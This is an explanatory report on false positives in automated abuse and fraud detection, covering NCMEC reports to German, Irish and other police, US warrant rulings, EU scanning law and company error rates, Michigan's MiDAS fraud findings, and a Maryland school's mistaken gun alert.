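Investigators testifying in New Mexico in February 2026 called many of Meta's tips "junk" and said they believed AI had filed them. Their testimony is good evidence of the work these tips create, but weaker evidence of how often Meta is wrong, because nobody counted and officers usually cannot tell from a report whether a person at the company looked at it first. Complaints about thin reports have also reached Congress. ThreatCluster's *NCMEC Reports Surge in Child Exploitation Linked to AI and Tech Giants*, an automated summary and so a weak source, describes a Senate inquiry into eight companies, including Meta and Roblox,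 that together sent about 17 million reports, many without essential details.

### Germany's missing half

The Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), Germany's federal criminal police, receives NCMEC's reports about users in Germany. In 2024 it received 205,728, of which 106,353 (51.7%) were criminally relevant under German law, according to a joint press release by the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner against child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025)). The other 99,375 were not.

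The proportion seems to have changed little since. Meister (2026) writes in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, an article for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day in June 2026 and that only slightly more than half were relevant. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, called the rest "Falschmeldungen", or false reports.

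That word suggests that a program mistook something harmless for abuse. This must have happened in some cases, but there are several other ways for a report to end up in that half:

- The content may break American law or a company's rules without breaking German law. Germany punishes the possession of child pornography only if it shows a real or realistic event, so a report about somebody who stored a cartoon can be correct in California and irrelevant in Berlin.
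- Teenagers may have made the picture themselves. German law exempts sexual pictures of 14- to 17-year-olds if they were made with the consent of those shown and only for private use.
- The age may be uncertain. A company that can't tell whether somebody is 17 or 19 has good reason to report, and a police officer who can't tell either has no offence to pursue.
- The report may be too thin, for example if it says that a chat was suspicious but leaves out most of the chat.

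Missing information about the user's location probably accounts for few of the 99,375 reports. According to a BKA chart, staff first decide whether a report is criminally relevant, then look for the responsible police force and investigative leads, and then pass the case on. A report with an illegal picture but no usable address should therefore count as relevant and fail at the second step.

Vogtschmidt also objects that these reports intrude on the intimate privacy of minors, whom the system is meant to protect. This can happen even when the detector works correctly. If two 16-year-olds legally exchange a nude picture and a company sends it to NCMEC, which passes it to the BKA, several strangers will have looked at a naked teenager for no purpose.

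The number of reports grew from 55,635 in 2020 to 180,287 in 2023, and rose by another 25,441 in 2024. Relevant reports rose by 17,017 between 2023 and 2024, from 89,336 according to a parliamentary paper (Bundestag, 2025). About two thirds of that year's increase was therefore relevant, and the share of relevant reports went up. Two years are too few to establish a trend, but they are some evidence against the idea that additional reports are mostly irrelevant.

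A criminally relevant report does not establish guilt. It could, for example, concern a parent who passed on a picture to warn others. In 2021 Germany raised the minimum penalty for distributing or possessing child pornography to one year in prison, so prosecutors could no longer drop cases against such parents, or against teachers who had done the same. Parliament lowered the minimum again in 2024.

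Local police receive far fewer cases than the 205,000 reports suggest. BKA president Holger Münch said that those reports led the BKA to forward cases to state authorities about 16,000 times, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. He also said that 75% of leads identify a suspect. If that applied to all the relevant reports, about 80,000 of them would have identified a suspect, or five for each forwarded case. This is possible because one account can generate many reports, but Münch may also have based the 75% on a different total.

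The published record ends there. In September 2026 members of the AfD, the largest opposition party, asked the government how many of the 106,353 reports had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions, and whether a person always checks a hash match before anyone is prosecuted (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues (2026), in *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*). These are the right questions, because the answers would show how many German households police searched because of a report and found nothing.

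### Ireland, Switzerland and Austria

The Irish figures are small and old but more informative, because they separate reports that were wrong about the material from those that failed for other reasons. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, obtained them from the police and published them in 2022. Irish police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020. They confirmed 852 (20.3%) as CSAM and found that 471 (11.2%) were not.

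Four fifths of the Irish reports were not confirmed, and a ninth were false positives. Critics of scanning can correctly cite the first figure and defenders the second, but more than two thirds of the referrals were neither confirmed nor false positives. If Germany had the same share of clear false positives as Ireland, about 23,000 of its 99,375 irrelevant reports would be detector or reviewer errors. This is only a guess at the scale, because the two police forces may sort borderline pictures differently and companies have changed their systems since 2020.

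Campaigners against EU scanning plans often quote the Swiss federal police, fedpol, as saying that about 80% of the reports it receives from automated detection are not criminally relevant. This figure uses the same measure as the German one, not the Irish one. It includes content that is legal in Switzerland and reports with too little information to judge, so it does not mean that the programs make mistakes 80% of the time.

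| Country and year | Reports from NCMEC | What police counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2024 | 205,728 | Relevant under German law | 106,353 | 52% |
| Germany, 2024 | 205,728 | Cases forwarded to the states | about 16,000 | 8% |
| Britain, 2021 | 102,842 | Sent to local forces | 20,038 | 19% |
| Ireland, 2020 | 4,192 | Confirmed as CSAM | 852 | 20% |
| Ireland, 2020 | 4,192 | Found not to be CSAM | 471 | 11% |

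Only the last row measures anything close to a false positive, and even that row doesn't measure whether the people involved were at fault. A referral with a real abuse image could still concern someone who was sent it without asking for it.

Other countries don't keep the records needed for such a row. In April 2026, Austria's interior ministry told a member of parliament that NCMEC's reports reach Austria in two broad groups, one combining possession of pictures with physical abuse and the other covering enticement. The ministry said it keeps no statistics on the individual offences (Austrian Parliament, 2026).

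Doing better would take little extra work, because police already have to look at each report before rejecting it. If they also ticked one of six or seven reasons for the rejection (harmless picture, adult, legal between teenagers, legal drawing, age unclear, too little information), every company could learn its own error rate from the people best placed to know it.

### When American police need a warrant to open the file

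In the United States, police sometimes need a warrant to look at the picture in a report. This depends largely on whether anyone at the company looked at it first.

The US Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company's employee has opened a file, police may generally open the same file without a warrant, because they learn nothing that the private search had not already revealed. Cases are more difficult when only a program has examined the file.

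In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's hash filter matched one of four pictures attached to an email. AOL sent the email to NCMEC without opening it, and an NCMEC analyst opened the email and all four attachments. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC is part of the government, or at least acts as its agent, and that the analyst had carried out a search. NCMEC describes itself as a private charity, but it has legal powers and duties that other charities lack.

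In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's system matched four email attachments to pictures that its employees had earlier classified as abuse. Nobody at Google opened the attachments. NCMEC passed on Google's report, and an officer in San Diego opened the files without a warrant. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled the search unlawful because Google had told the police only what general kind of picture to expect, and the officer learned much more by looking.

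Before *Wilson*, the appeals courts covering Texas and Ohio had ruled, in 2018 and 2020, that police may open a hash-matched file without a warrant because the match already makes its content nearly certain. In 2024, however, the appeals court covering New York agreed with *Wilson* that police need a warrant, though it allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. A cautious police force therefore gets a warrant unless the report says that an employee viewed the file.

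All of these cases involved hash matches, for which somebody had seen an earlier copy of the file. When a classifier flags a new picture and reports it automatically, nobody has seen any copy, so the argument that police already know what is in the file is much weaker.

Police need a warrant to see the picture in an automated report. Getting one can take days or weeks, during which evidence may disappear, as The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material on social media* explains in its summary of a Guardian investigation. Automated reports also often lack the details police need to apply for a warrant, though the picture itself might contain them.

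Human review before a report therefore helps even people who care only about catching offenders, because it removes some false positives and lets the police start sooner on the rest. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each of the 61.8 million files from 2025, the work would take about 515,000 hours, or a year's work for about 320 full-time reviewers. Many videos would need longer. The handful of companies that send most of the reports could clearly afford this, though the work is miserable. Under *Wilson*, reviewers would also have to look again at pictures that colleagues had confirmed years before, because having seen an identical copy is not enough.

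As a side effect, the rule rewards a company for having an employee open the file, regardless of how carefully the employee considers it. A two-second glance would solve the warrant problem but might leave most of the borderline errors in place. In the San Francisco father's case, an employee looked at the photographs and did not catch the error.

### What a wrong report does to a person

The father in San Francisco was lucky in one sense, because the police cleared him before he knew they were investigating.

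Police arrested Nigel Lang, from Sheffield in England, in 2011 on suspicion of sharing indecent images of children and took away his family's computers. He had to live away from home and could not see his young son without supervision. The computers contained nothing illegal. Lang learned years later that the police had come because somebody had typed an extra digit into an internet address when asking which household had used it. BuzzFeed News reported in 2017 that Hertfordshire police had paid him £60,000 in compensation.

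Lang's case is relevant even though it did not start with a faulty classifier, because police also have to trace an internet address to a person when they act on NCMEC reports, which often identify a user only by that address. Even if the detector and the reviewer are right and the picture is illegal, a mistake in tracing the address can send officers to the wrong home. Seizing devices and separating a parent from a child also happen at the start of an investigation, when the evidence is weakest, because police who wait may lose the evidence or leave a child in danger. That is a strong reason to act quickly on a good report, but it also makes the report's quality very important, since the suspect suffers the worst harm before anyone has checked the claim against the contents of a computer.

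Police may keep an innocent person on file afterwards. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that Irish police kept information about the people in NCMEC's referrals, including those whose pictures turned out not to be CSAM, and argued that this was unlawful. These people may never learn that anyone suspected them, which would leave them unable to correct the record. An officer who later finds it may give it more weight than it deserves.

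Police also send companies reports they have not checked. In 2025 the BKA told Flokinet, a hosting company, that its servers held child pornography at two addresses and urgently asked it to remove the material. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) identifies the videos at those addresses as a documentary scene with the film composer Hans Zimmer and a song by a Spanish opera singer. Flokinet's site only displayed videos from YouTube, and it had been offline for about six months.

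Flokinet explained this to the BKA within two hours. The BKA withdrew the notice on the fourth day, after netzpolitik.org had sent it questions. A spokesperson said that in large investigations the BKA automatically collects links from criminal platforms and asks hosts to delete the content, and that in individual cases this could include links to legal material. By that account, the only evidence against the opera singer was that somebody had posted a link to his song on such a platform. Flokinet lost only some time. A smaller host, or one less confident in its own records, might have deleted the material and cut off the customer.

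### What correct reports achieve, and how volume slows them down

The reports are still useful. German police recorded 42,854 cases involving child pornography and 9,601 involving pornography of 14- to 17-year-olds in 2024, according to the figures that Rupp and colleagues cite. The 16,000 cases that the BKA forwarded from NCMEC's reports would equal about 30% of that total. The comparison is rough, since one forwarded case may produce several recorded offences or none, but it suggests that German police would miss many offences without the reports.

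Some reports concern children in immediate danger. In 2025, NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 urgent reports, including more than 800 about an offender who had travelled to meet a child. It also received an average of 137 reports a day of financial sextortion, in which the offender obtains a sexual picture, usually from a teenage boy, and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American boys who killed themselves after being extorted this way. A fair assessment of reporting has to consider both the wrongly reported parents, who may suffer badly for a year or more, and the boys whose lives a timely, correct report can save.

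But only about one report in 400 is urgent, and the police have to find it among the rest. Even a small excess of reports over what a unit can handle can cause a long delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit can assess 100 reports a day and receives 110. After 250 working days it has a backlog of 2,500, and a new report waits five weeks if the unit takes them in order. If the companies had checked their reports first and dropped the fifth that were plainly harmless, the unit would receive 88 a day and have no lasting backlog.

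Sorting reports by urgency helps, and NCMEC puts a lot of work into it, but sorting depends on what the company includes in each report. A report that contains a username and an unopened file looks the same whether the file shows a child being abused this week or a toddler in a paddling pool.

Germany's detectives see the reports as essential. In April 2026, as the EU's temporary permission for companies to scan messages ran out, their union, BDK (2026), demanded that lawmakers secure one kind of scanning, hash matching, as the minimum standard, along with a European infrastructure for processing the reports. Münch's main request was that internet providers be required to keep records of who used which IP address for three months. He expects this would raise the share of leads that identify a suspect from 75% to 95%. It would reduce everyone's privacy, including that of people no detector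 has ever flagged, but it would make reports that are already correct more useful.

Companies could assess reports before sending them to the police, as the hotlines that take reports of illegal content from the public already do. Hotline staff assess whether a tip describes a crime before they send it to the BKA. Meister notes that the BKA received more than 31,000 tips about child pornography this way in 2024. That is less than a sixth of the number that came from NCMEC, so the companies would need many more reviewers than the hotlines have, but they also have much more money.

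## European scanning law and the error rates that companies report

EU law already requires companies that scan private messages to do part of the checking that hotlines do. They must have a person confirm some kinds of flags before reporting them, and must publish how often their technology is wrong. These figures are the best public record of errors in the search for CSAM. They range from 0% to 20%, but the companies calculated them so differently that they can't be used to tell which company makes the fewest mistakes.

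### Five companies in one table

The European Commission collected the figures in November 2025 for its second report on the EU's temporary scanning law. They cover 2023 and 2024 and come from Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a French social app popular with teenagers. The law applies only to messaging and webmail, so Google's figures exclude its photo storage.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the company divided |
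|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 18 of 1,576 (1.14%) | 10 of 1,834 (0.54%) | Flags that reviewers rejected, by all flags |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flags on which moderators took no action, by all flags |
| Meta | 11,600 of 3.6 million (0.32%) | 1,800 of 1.5 million (0.12%) | Items restored after an appeal, by items Meta acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | Account actions reversed, by appeals |
| Microsoft | none | none | Too little data, according to Microsoft |

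Google and Yubo count the flags that their own staff rejected. Meta counts only the mistakes that it corrected on appeal, after it had acted on an item. If Meta wrongly removes a picture and the user doesn't appeal, the removal counts as correct.

LinkedIn's 0% result comes from dividing 0 by 0, which has no value. The Commission also lists one complaint to LinkedIn in 2024, so the second entry should presumably be 0 of 1. Microsoft gave no rate but said it reversed decisions on 34 items. It reported no appeals, so it must have found those mistakes another way.

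Whether Google's error rate rose or fell from 2023 to 2024 depends on how it is calculated. In 2023 Google reported 635 accounts for sending CSAM and restored 10 accounts after complaints. In 2024 it reported 503 and restored 19. Dividing restored accounts by reported accounts, which is close to Meta's method, gives an error rate that rose from 1.6% to 3.8%. The 2024 rate is about 30 times Meta's. By Google's own method, its error rate halved. The comparison is rough, since Meta counts items rather than accounts and some complaints may concern suspensions from the year before.

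None of these figures is strictly a false positive rate, and Google, Meta and Yubo didn't say how many items they had scanned. The Commission nevertheless cites the claimed PhotoDNA rate of 1 in 50 billion alongside them. At that rate, Google would have had to scan about 900 billion items in 2023 to produce 18 wrong matches, or about 2,000 for every person in the EU. That is hard to believe, so most of the 18 probably have another explanation. Google may use a less precise hash, the list it matches against may contain harmless pictures, or its reviewers may judge borderline pictures differently from the people who put them on the list.

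The Commission concludes that human reviewers "overwhelmingly" confirm what the technology flags. Google's figures support this more strongly than Yubo's. Meta, which supplied more than 99% of all the items in both years, gave no figure for what its reviewers confirmed.

### Matching compared with classifying

Google's figures cover only hash matching, while Yubo's cover only new CSAM and grooming, which software has to classify without a list of known images. Google's reviewers rejected about one flag in 88 in 2023 and one in 183 in 2024. Yubo's moderators took no action on one flag in five and then about one in eight. The gap is far too large to be chance, and one would expect software to make more errors when interpreting a conversation than when recognising a listed picture.

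Yubo's 13% figure doesn't show how much worse classifiers are in general. Yubo introduces young people to strangers, so grooming is probably much more common there than in ordinary email. If the same classifier scanned email, a larger share of its flags would be wrong because grooming is rarer there. But 13% may overstate Yubo's mistakes, since a moderator who takes no action may think a flag is justified but the evidence too thin.

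Yubo reported the percentage of flags that its moderators upheld, but not the number of flags. In 2023 the moderators upheld 80%, and Yubo suspended 7,718 accounts in the EU for new CSAM or for soliciting or exploiting a child. If each suspension corresponds to one upheld flag, moderators dismissed about 1,900 other flags that year. A similar estimate for 2024 gives about 670 dismissed flags.

Google's counts are so small that the halving of its error rate may be due to chance. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large between the two years would occur about one time in 20. A single harmless picture on the hash list, sent by ten people, could account for all the errors in 2024.

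Google told the Commission that it also uses classifiers to find new CSAM, but their results appear to be missing. For 2023, subtracting 18 rejections from 1,576 matches gives 1,558, exactly the number of CSAM items Google says it identified. The same subtraction works for 2024. Either the classifiers found no CSAM in the messages covered, or Google left out what they found. Either way, outsiders still have no error rate for the kind of system that flagged the two fathers' photographs.

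Better data on classifiers' error rates is becoming more important because grooming reports concerning the EU rose from about 7,700 in 2022 to 32,300 in 2023 and 106,100 in 2024. Part of the 2024 increase probably comes from a US law that began requiring companies to report enticement that year.

### What a low reversal rate can mean

The companies also told the Commission how many users complained and how often they succeeded:

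| Company and year | Complaints | Reversals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | 297 | 10 accounts | 3.4% |
| Google, 2024 | 216 | 19 accounts | 8.8% |
| Meta, 2023 | about 254,500 | about 11,600 items | 4.6% |
| Meta, 2024 | about 76,900 | about 1,800 items | 2.3% |
| Yubo, 2023 | 1,159 | about 50 accounts | 4.3% |
| Yubo, 2024 | 31 | 0 accounts | 0% |

Most complaints failed, perhaps because the companies were right. Offenders lose nothing by appealing and may value their accounts highly, so many hopeless appeals are likely. If nearly all the flags came from matching known images, as Google's did, a failure rate above 90% would be reasonable.

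Appeals that don't work, such as the San Francisco father's appeals to Google, would produce the same numbers. Under Meta's method, his case would count as a correct decision.

Meta's share is far below the roughly 30% of contested decisions that platforms reverse under the Digital Services Act. This may be because CSAM detection is more accurate than moderation in general, or because reviewers are more afraid of restoring an abuser's account than of rejecting an innocent person's appeal. Both probably contribute, but the totals don't show how much each does.

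Meta's error rate is the share of items that users contested multiplied by the share of those that Meta restored. In 2023 these were 7.1% and 4.6%, which gives 0.32%. In 2024 they were 5.1% and 2.3%. Both could have fallen because the detector improved, but also because the appeal form discouraged more users and reviewers became stricter. Even if Meta decided every appeal correctly, the uncontested items could contain many more mistakes. If Meta was wrong about those as often as about the contested ones, it made about 164,000 mistakes in 2023 instead of 11,600. That is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, but the data don't rule it out.

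The rise in successful appeals at Google in 2024 might mean that reviewers had begun to take seriously the outside documents Google had promised to accept, which would be an improvement, or that Google was suspending more innocent people. The counts, 10 and 19 accounts, are too small to support either explanation.

Yubo's complaints fell by 97% while its cases fell by 42%. The 2024 entry covers complaints about child safety suspensions, but the 2023 entry may also have included other complaints. The drop from 50 restored accounts to none is not evidence that Yubo stopped making mistakes. The Commission also declined to draw conclusions from the appeals, because the companies had not explained why they reinstated users.

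### How the law lapsed and came back

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. In December 2020 it began to cover messaging and webmail, so companies could no longer rely on general data protection law to scan them. In July 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption that allowed, but did not require, companies to look for child sexual abuse. It later extended the exemption to 3 April 2026.

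The Commission then proposed extending the exemption by two years. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, supported the proposal unchanged, while Parliament wanted a shorter extension, until August 2027. Talks failed on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports that Parliament rejected the proposal ten days later by 311 votes to 228. The exemption then lapsed.

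In July the Council sent Parliament a new text. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* records 314 votes for rejecting it and 276 against. But rejection at that stage required 360 votes, an absolute majority of all members, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). The attempt to reject the text therefore failed, and scanning became lawful again.

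Parliament excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The Council accepted this on 23 July but said it was not committing to the same exclusion in the permanent law, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026). The new exemption runs until 3 April 2028.

### What the 2026 law requires

The EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) guards against false positives mainly by requiring a person to confirm new material or suspected grooming before a company reports it to the police or to an organisation such as NCMEC. For matches with known CSAM, it requires only general human oversight and, "where necessary", human intervention, so a company may report a match that nobody has looked at.

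The difference in treatment makes sense given the gap between Google's error rates and Yubo's. But Google's reviewers rejected 28 matches in two years, and without their review those pictures could have gone to NCMEC as CSAM.

The confirmation rule applies only to reports, so it would allow a company to close an account on a classifier's score alone and have a person look only before it files a report. General EU data protection law, which stays in force, restricts fully automated decisions. The rule also doesn't specify what the reviewer must consider. A Google employee confirmed the San Francisco father's photographs, so the report about him would have met the requirement.

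The European Parliament and Council of the EU set no numerical limit on errors. Companies must keep errors as low as possible and correct the consequences without delay. The first requirement is unworkable if taken literally, because a company can always reduce false positives by raising its threshold and missing more abuse. A minimum for the share of flags that reviewers confirm would be much easier to enforce.

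A company that removes content or blocks an account must tell the user how to complain to it, to a data protection authority and to a court. The duty doesn't apply when a company reports someone but leaves the account alone, so a person could face a police investigation without hearing from the company. Even when the duty applies, the company doesn't have to identify the item. The right to go to court has had little visible effect so far, since no company reported such a case for 2023 or 2024.

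Every year, companies must publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology they use. The 2021 law already required this, but all five companies combined the figures for their technologies. They also did not use the Commission's standard form, saying it had arrived too late in the reporting period. The new law provides for another form, which would help a great deal if it specified how to calculate the rates. Companies would need to state how many items each technology scanned and flagged, how many flags a person reviewed and rejected, and how many decisions the company later reversed and why.

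The first reports under the new law are due by 1 February 2027, according to *Chat Control 2*, a post on a Swedish campaign blog (Alexandersson, 2026). The Commission's evaluation is due in February 2028, about two months before the law expires.

### The permanent law

The Commission proposed a permanent regulation, which opponents call "chat control", in May 2022. In late September 2026, at their sixth round of political talks, negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission failed to agree on the scanning of private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). The next round is due on 8 December.

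Much of the dispute is about whether companies may search for new material as well as known material. According to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), which draws on a leaked German diplomatic cable, at least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Some others would allow only known images. Parliament wants searches to cover only known material, to target specific users and to be approved in advance. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, describes the advance approval as approval by a judge.

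Parliament's version would produce far fewer false positives, because companies would not assess new pictures or conversations and would search only people already under suspicion. But it would defeat much of the purpose of scanning, since a company's flag is often the first sign that somebody is an abuser.

Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 2 December, as the governments' ambassadors met, that Ireland, which chairs the Council, had proposed dropping the explicit protection of encrypted messages under voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association fears this would allow companies to check messages on a user's device before encrypting them.

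Encryption also affects how much scanning can find. Chat, messaging and email services accounted for 62% of NCMEC's reports concerning the EU in 2023 but only 36% in 2024. The Commission links the fall to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning.

### Is the scanning proportionate?

EU law allows interference with private communications only if it is necessary and proportionate to its aim. The Commission had to assess whether the exemption met this standard and wrote that its data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer". It then found "no indications" that the exemption was disproportionate.

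Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for Germany's Pirate Party, criticizes this reasoning in *Chat control evaluation report*. He argues that the Commission has failed to link scanning to convictions, that the technologies make significant errors, and that lawmakers shouldn't make an exemption permanent on such evidence. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have also urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

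He is right that when data are too poor to show whether scanning is proportionate, finding no sign of a problem means little. The figures for benefits are no better than those for errors. Member states reported identifying 22,473 child victims in 2024, but 19,344 of them were in Germany, whose total includes abuse with no connection to the internet. Austria counted only the children it had identified through reports from NCMEC, and found six from 18,276 reports.

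Breyer's case about errors is weaker, because Google's reviewers confirmed about 99% of its matches and only Yubo reported a high error rate. The lack of data linking reports to convictions is also mostly due to poor record-keeping. Only Estonia and Sweden could confirm that the convictions they listed came from NCMEC's reports. Sweden listed 95 for 2023, so the reports do lead to convictions, but the total across the EU is unknown.

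Europol and child protection groups focus on the harm of not scanning. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that when Parliament let the exemption lapse, Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern and stressed the material's importance to criminal investigations. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the IWF told the Irish government that "children's safety online is at risk" unless negotiators agree on the permanent law without delay. The Commission adds that setting a minimum number of rescued children would be wrong, given how badly abuse harms each child. That is a fair reason to reject a quota, but it doesn't excuse the failure to count how many children are rescued.

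The lapse could provide better evidence than either side has now. For almost four months in 2026, companies had no EU exemption for scanning messages. If some companies stopped scanning, police could compare those months with the months before and after by counting the reports they received, the children they identified and the homes they searched without finding anything.

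## Michigan's benefit fraud accusations and a Maryland school's gun alarm

EU law now requires a person to confirm a suspected new abuse image before a company reports it. Michigan had no such safeguard from 2013 to 2015, when it used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, often without any employee looking at the case. Most of the accusations were wrong. In Maryland in 2025, three people reviewed a gun alert from a school camera and cancelled it within two minutes, but armed police still arrived 17 minutes later.

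### How MiDAS decided that somebody had lied

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) describes it as a $52 million system designed to save money by flagging fraud and removing human review from claims. State officials said it was saving money and rooting out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015).

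In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described MiDAS's rules as the claimants alleged them. The program compared what people had told the agency with what their employers reported, and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. Many mismatches are innocent, as when an employer enters the wrong date. The claimants said the program also created mismatches by spreading a person's pay evenly over a quarter. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost her job, and truthfully reported no pay for the other eight weeks, averaging would give her $500 in every week and make all eight reports look false.

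MiDAS then sent a questionnaire to the person's account on the agency's website, and the person had ten days to answer. Many of these people no longer received benefits and had no reason to log in. If they didn't answer, or if the program classified their answer as unsatisfactory, it automatically made a finding of fraud against them.

Fraud means a deliberate falsehood, and failing to answer a questionnaire is very weak evidence of one when most honest people never see it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the people with mismatched records had lied, that 90% of the liars ignored the questionnaire, and that 80% of the honest people never saw it. The chance that a person had lied would then rise from 5% to 5.6% if they didn't answer.

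The agency demanded the benefits back, with interest and a penalty of up to four times their amount. Someone accused of wrongly collecting $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds, according to WKAR (2017), and brought criminal charges against some of the accused. In July 2017 it dropped the charges against 186 people.

Michigan Public (2015) reported that a claimant named Patterson paid a lawyer with $2,000 he had set aside for taxes. An administrative judge found no evidence that he had committed fraud. David Blanchard, a lawyer for many of the claimants, told Northern Express that relatives sometimes believed the computer's accusations and would say, "You must have done something wrong."

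### What the state found when it checked

After members of Congress and other federal officials raised concerns, the agency reviewed 22,427 findings the computer had made on its own. It concluded that 20,965 of them (93%) did not involve fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

The agency completed a larger review in August 2017, and reports of its result seem to conflict. WKAR gives about 44,000 reversals, or 70%, while Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) gives 85%. The agency's breakdown explains the difference, because 85% applies only to the findings that the computer made alone:

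| Who made the finding | Findings | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, with some part played by an employee | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

Findings that involved an employee were wrong about half as often, but their 44% error rate was still far too high for fraud accusations. The comparison is rough because employees may have handled different kinds of cases. The true rates could be higher, since the agency was checking its own work and had some reason to find fewer mistakes.

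Some people whose fraud findings were reversed may have been overpaid because they or an employer made an honest mistake. They were still false positives, because MiDAS had accused them of fraud.

WKAR adds that the review covered people who had not appealed. Meta's reports to the EU count only decisions reversed on appeal as errors. By that method, MiDAS would have had an error rate of zero in these 62,784 cases, even though 70% of them were wrong. Michigan may be an extreme example, because many people never learned of the accusation in time to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency's notices inadequate in 2014. Among people who did appeal, the fraud finding was upheld only 8% of the time.

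### Refunds and lawsuits

The agency turned off automated fraud findings in August 2015, and employees now investigate before it accuses anyone. Two years later it was refunding $20.8 million, according to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The refunds average only about $470 per reversed case, perhaps because the state had not yet collected most of the money. They don't cover other losses, such as Patterson's legal costs.

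Claimants sued for those losses in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The state argued that they had sued too late, but in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the deadline ran from the day the state took their money, so the case could continue. In July 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond. The state agreed to settle for $20 million that October, seven years after it turned off the automated findings.

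The rest of MiDAS stayed in use. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that the system was programmed to allow payments to be stopped when it received conflicting information about an important fact. Pausing payments is much better than declaring someone a fraud, since the agency can pay the arrears later. But a pause isn't fully reversible for people with no other income, who may fall behind on rent in the meantime.

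### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

In 2023, Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland introduced Omnilert, a program that searches footage from the schools' existing cameras for objects that look like guns. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the company's monitoring staff review any detection above a set threshold before passing it on. The district's safety staff then validate or cancel the alert, and only they are supposed to call the police. Principals receive the alerts for information.

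On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were eating Doritos while they waited outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued an alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's safety director, a safety manager and a police department representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it. |
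| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". |

According to the students' lawsuit, as recounted in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers then ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no weapon, and one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert." Allen later said he had wondered whether he was about to die, according to ABC 17 News.

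Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how the principal had missed the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to zoom in. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The principal tried to contact safety staff but noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

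The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, says on its *Omnilert* page that the principal then sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original, mistaken alert. Unlike the live alert, the screenshot couldn't update to show a cancellation. By the time the message reached the responding officers, a program's guess about a picture had become a report of a person with a weapon. Police can overlook similar uncertainty when they arrest somebody on a face recognition match.

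The police department already had the information that could have stopped the response. One of its representatives had helped cancel the alert, and 10 of the 15 people who received the original notification were its employees.

### Whether the system worked as intended

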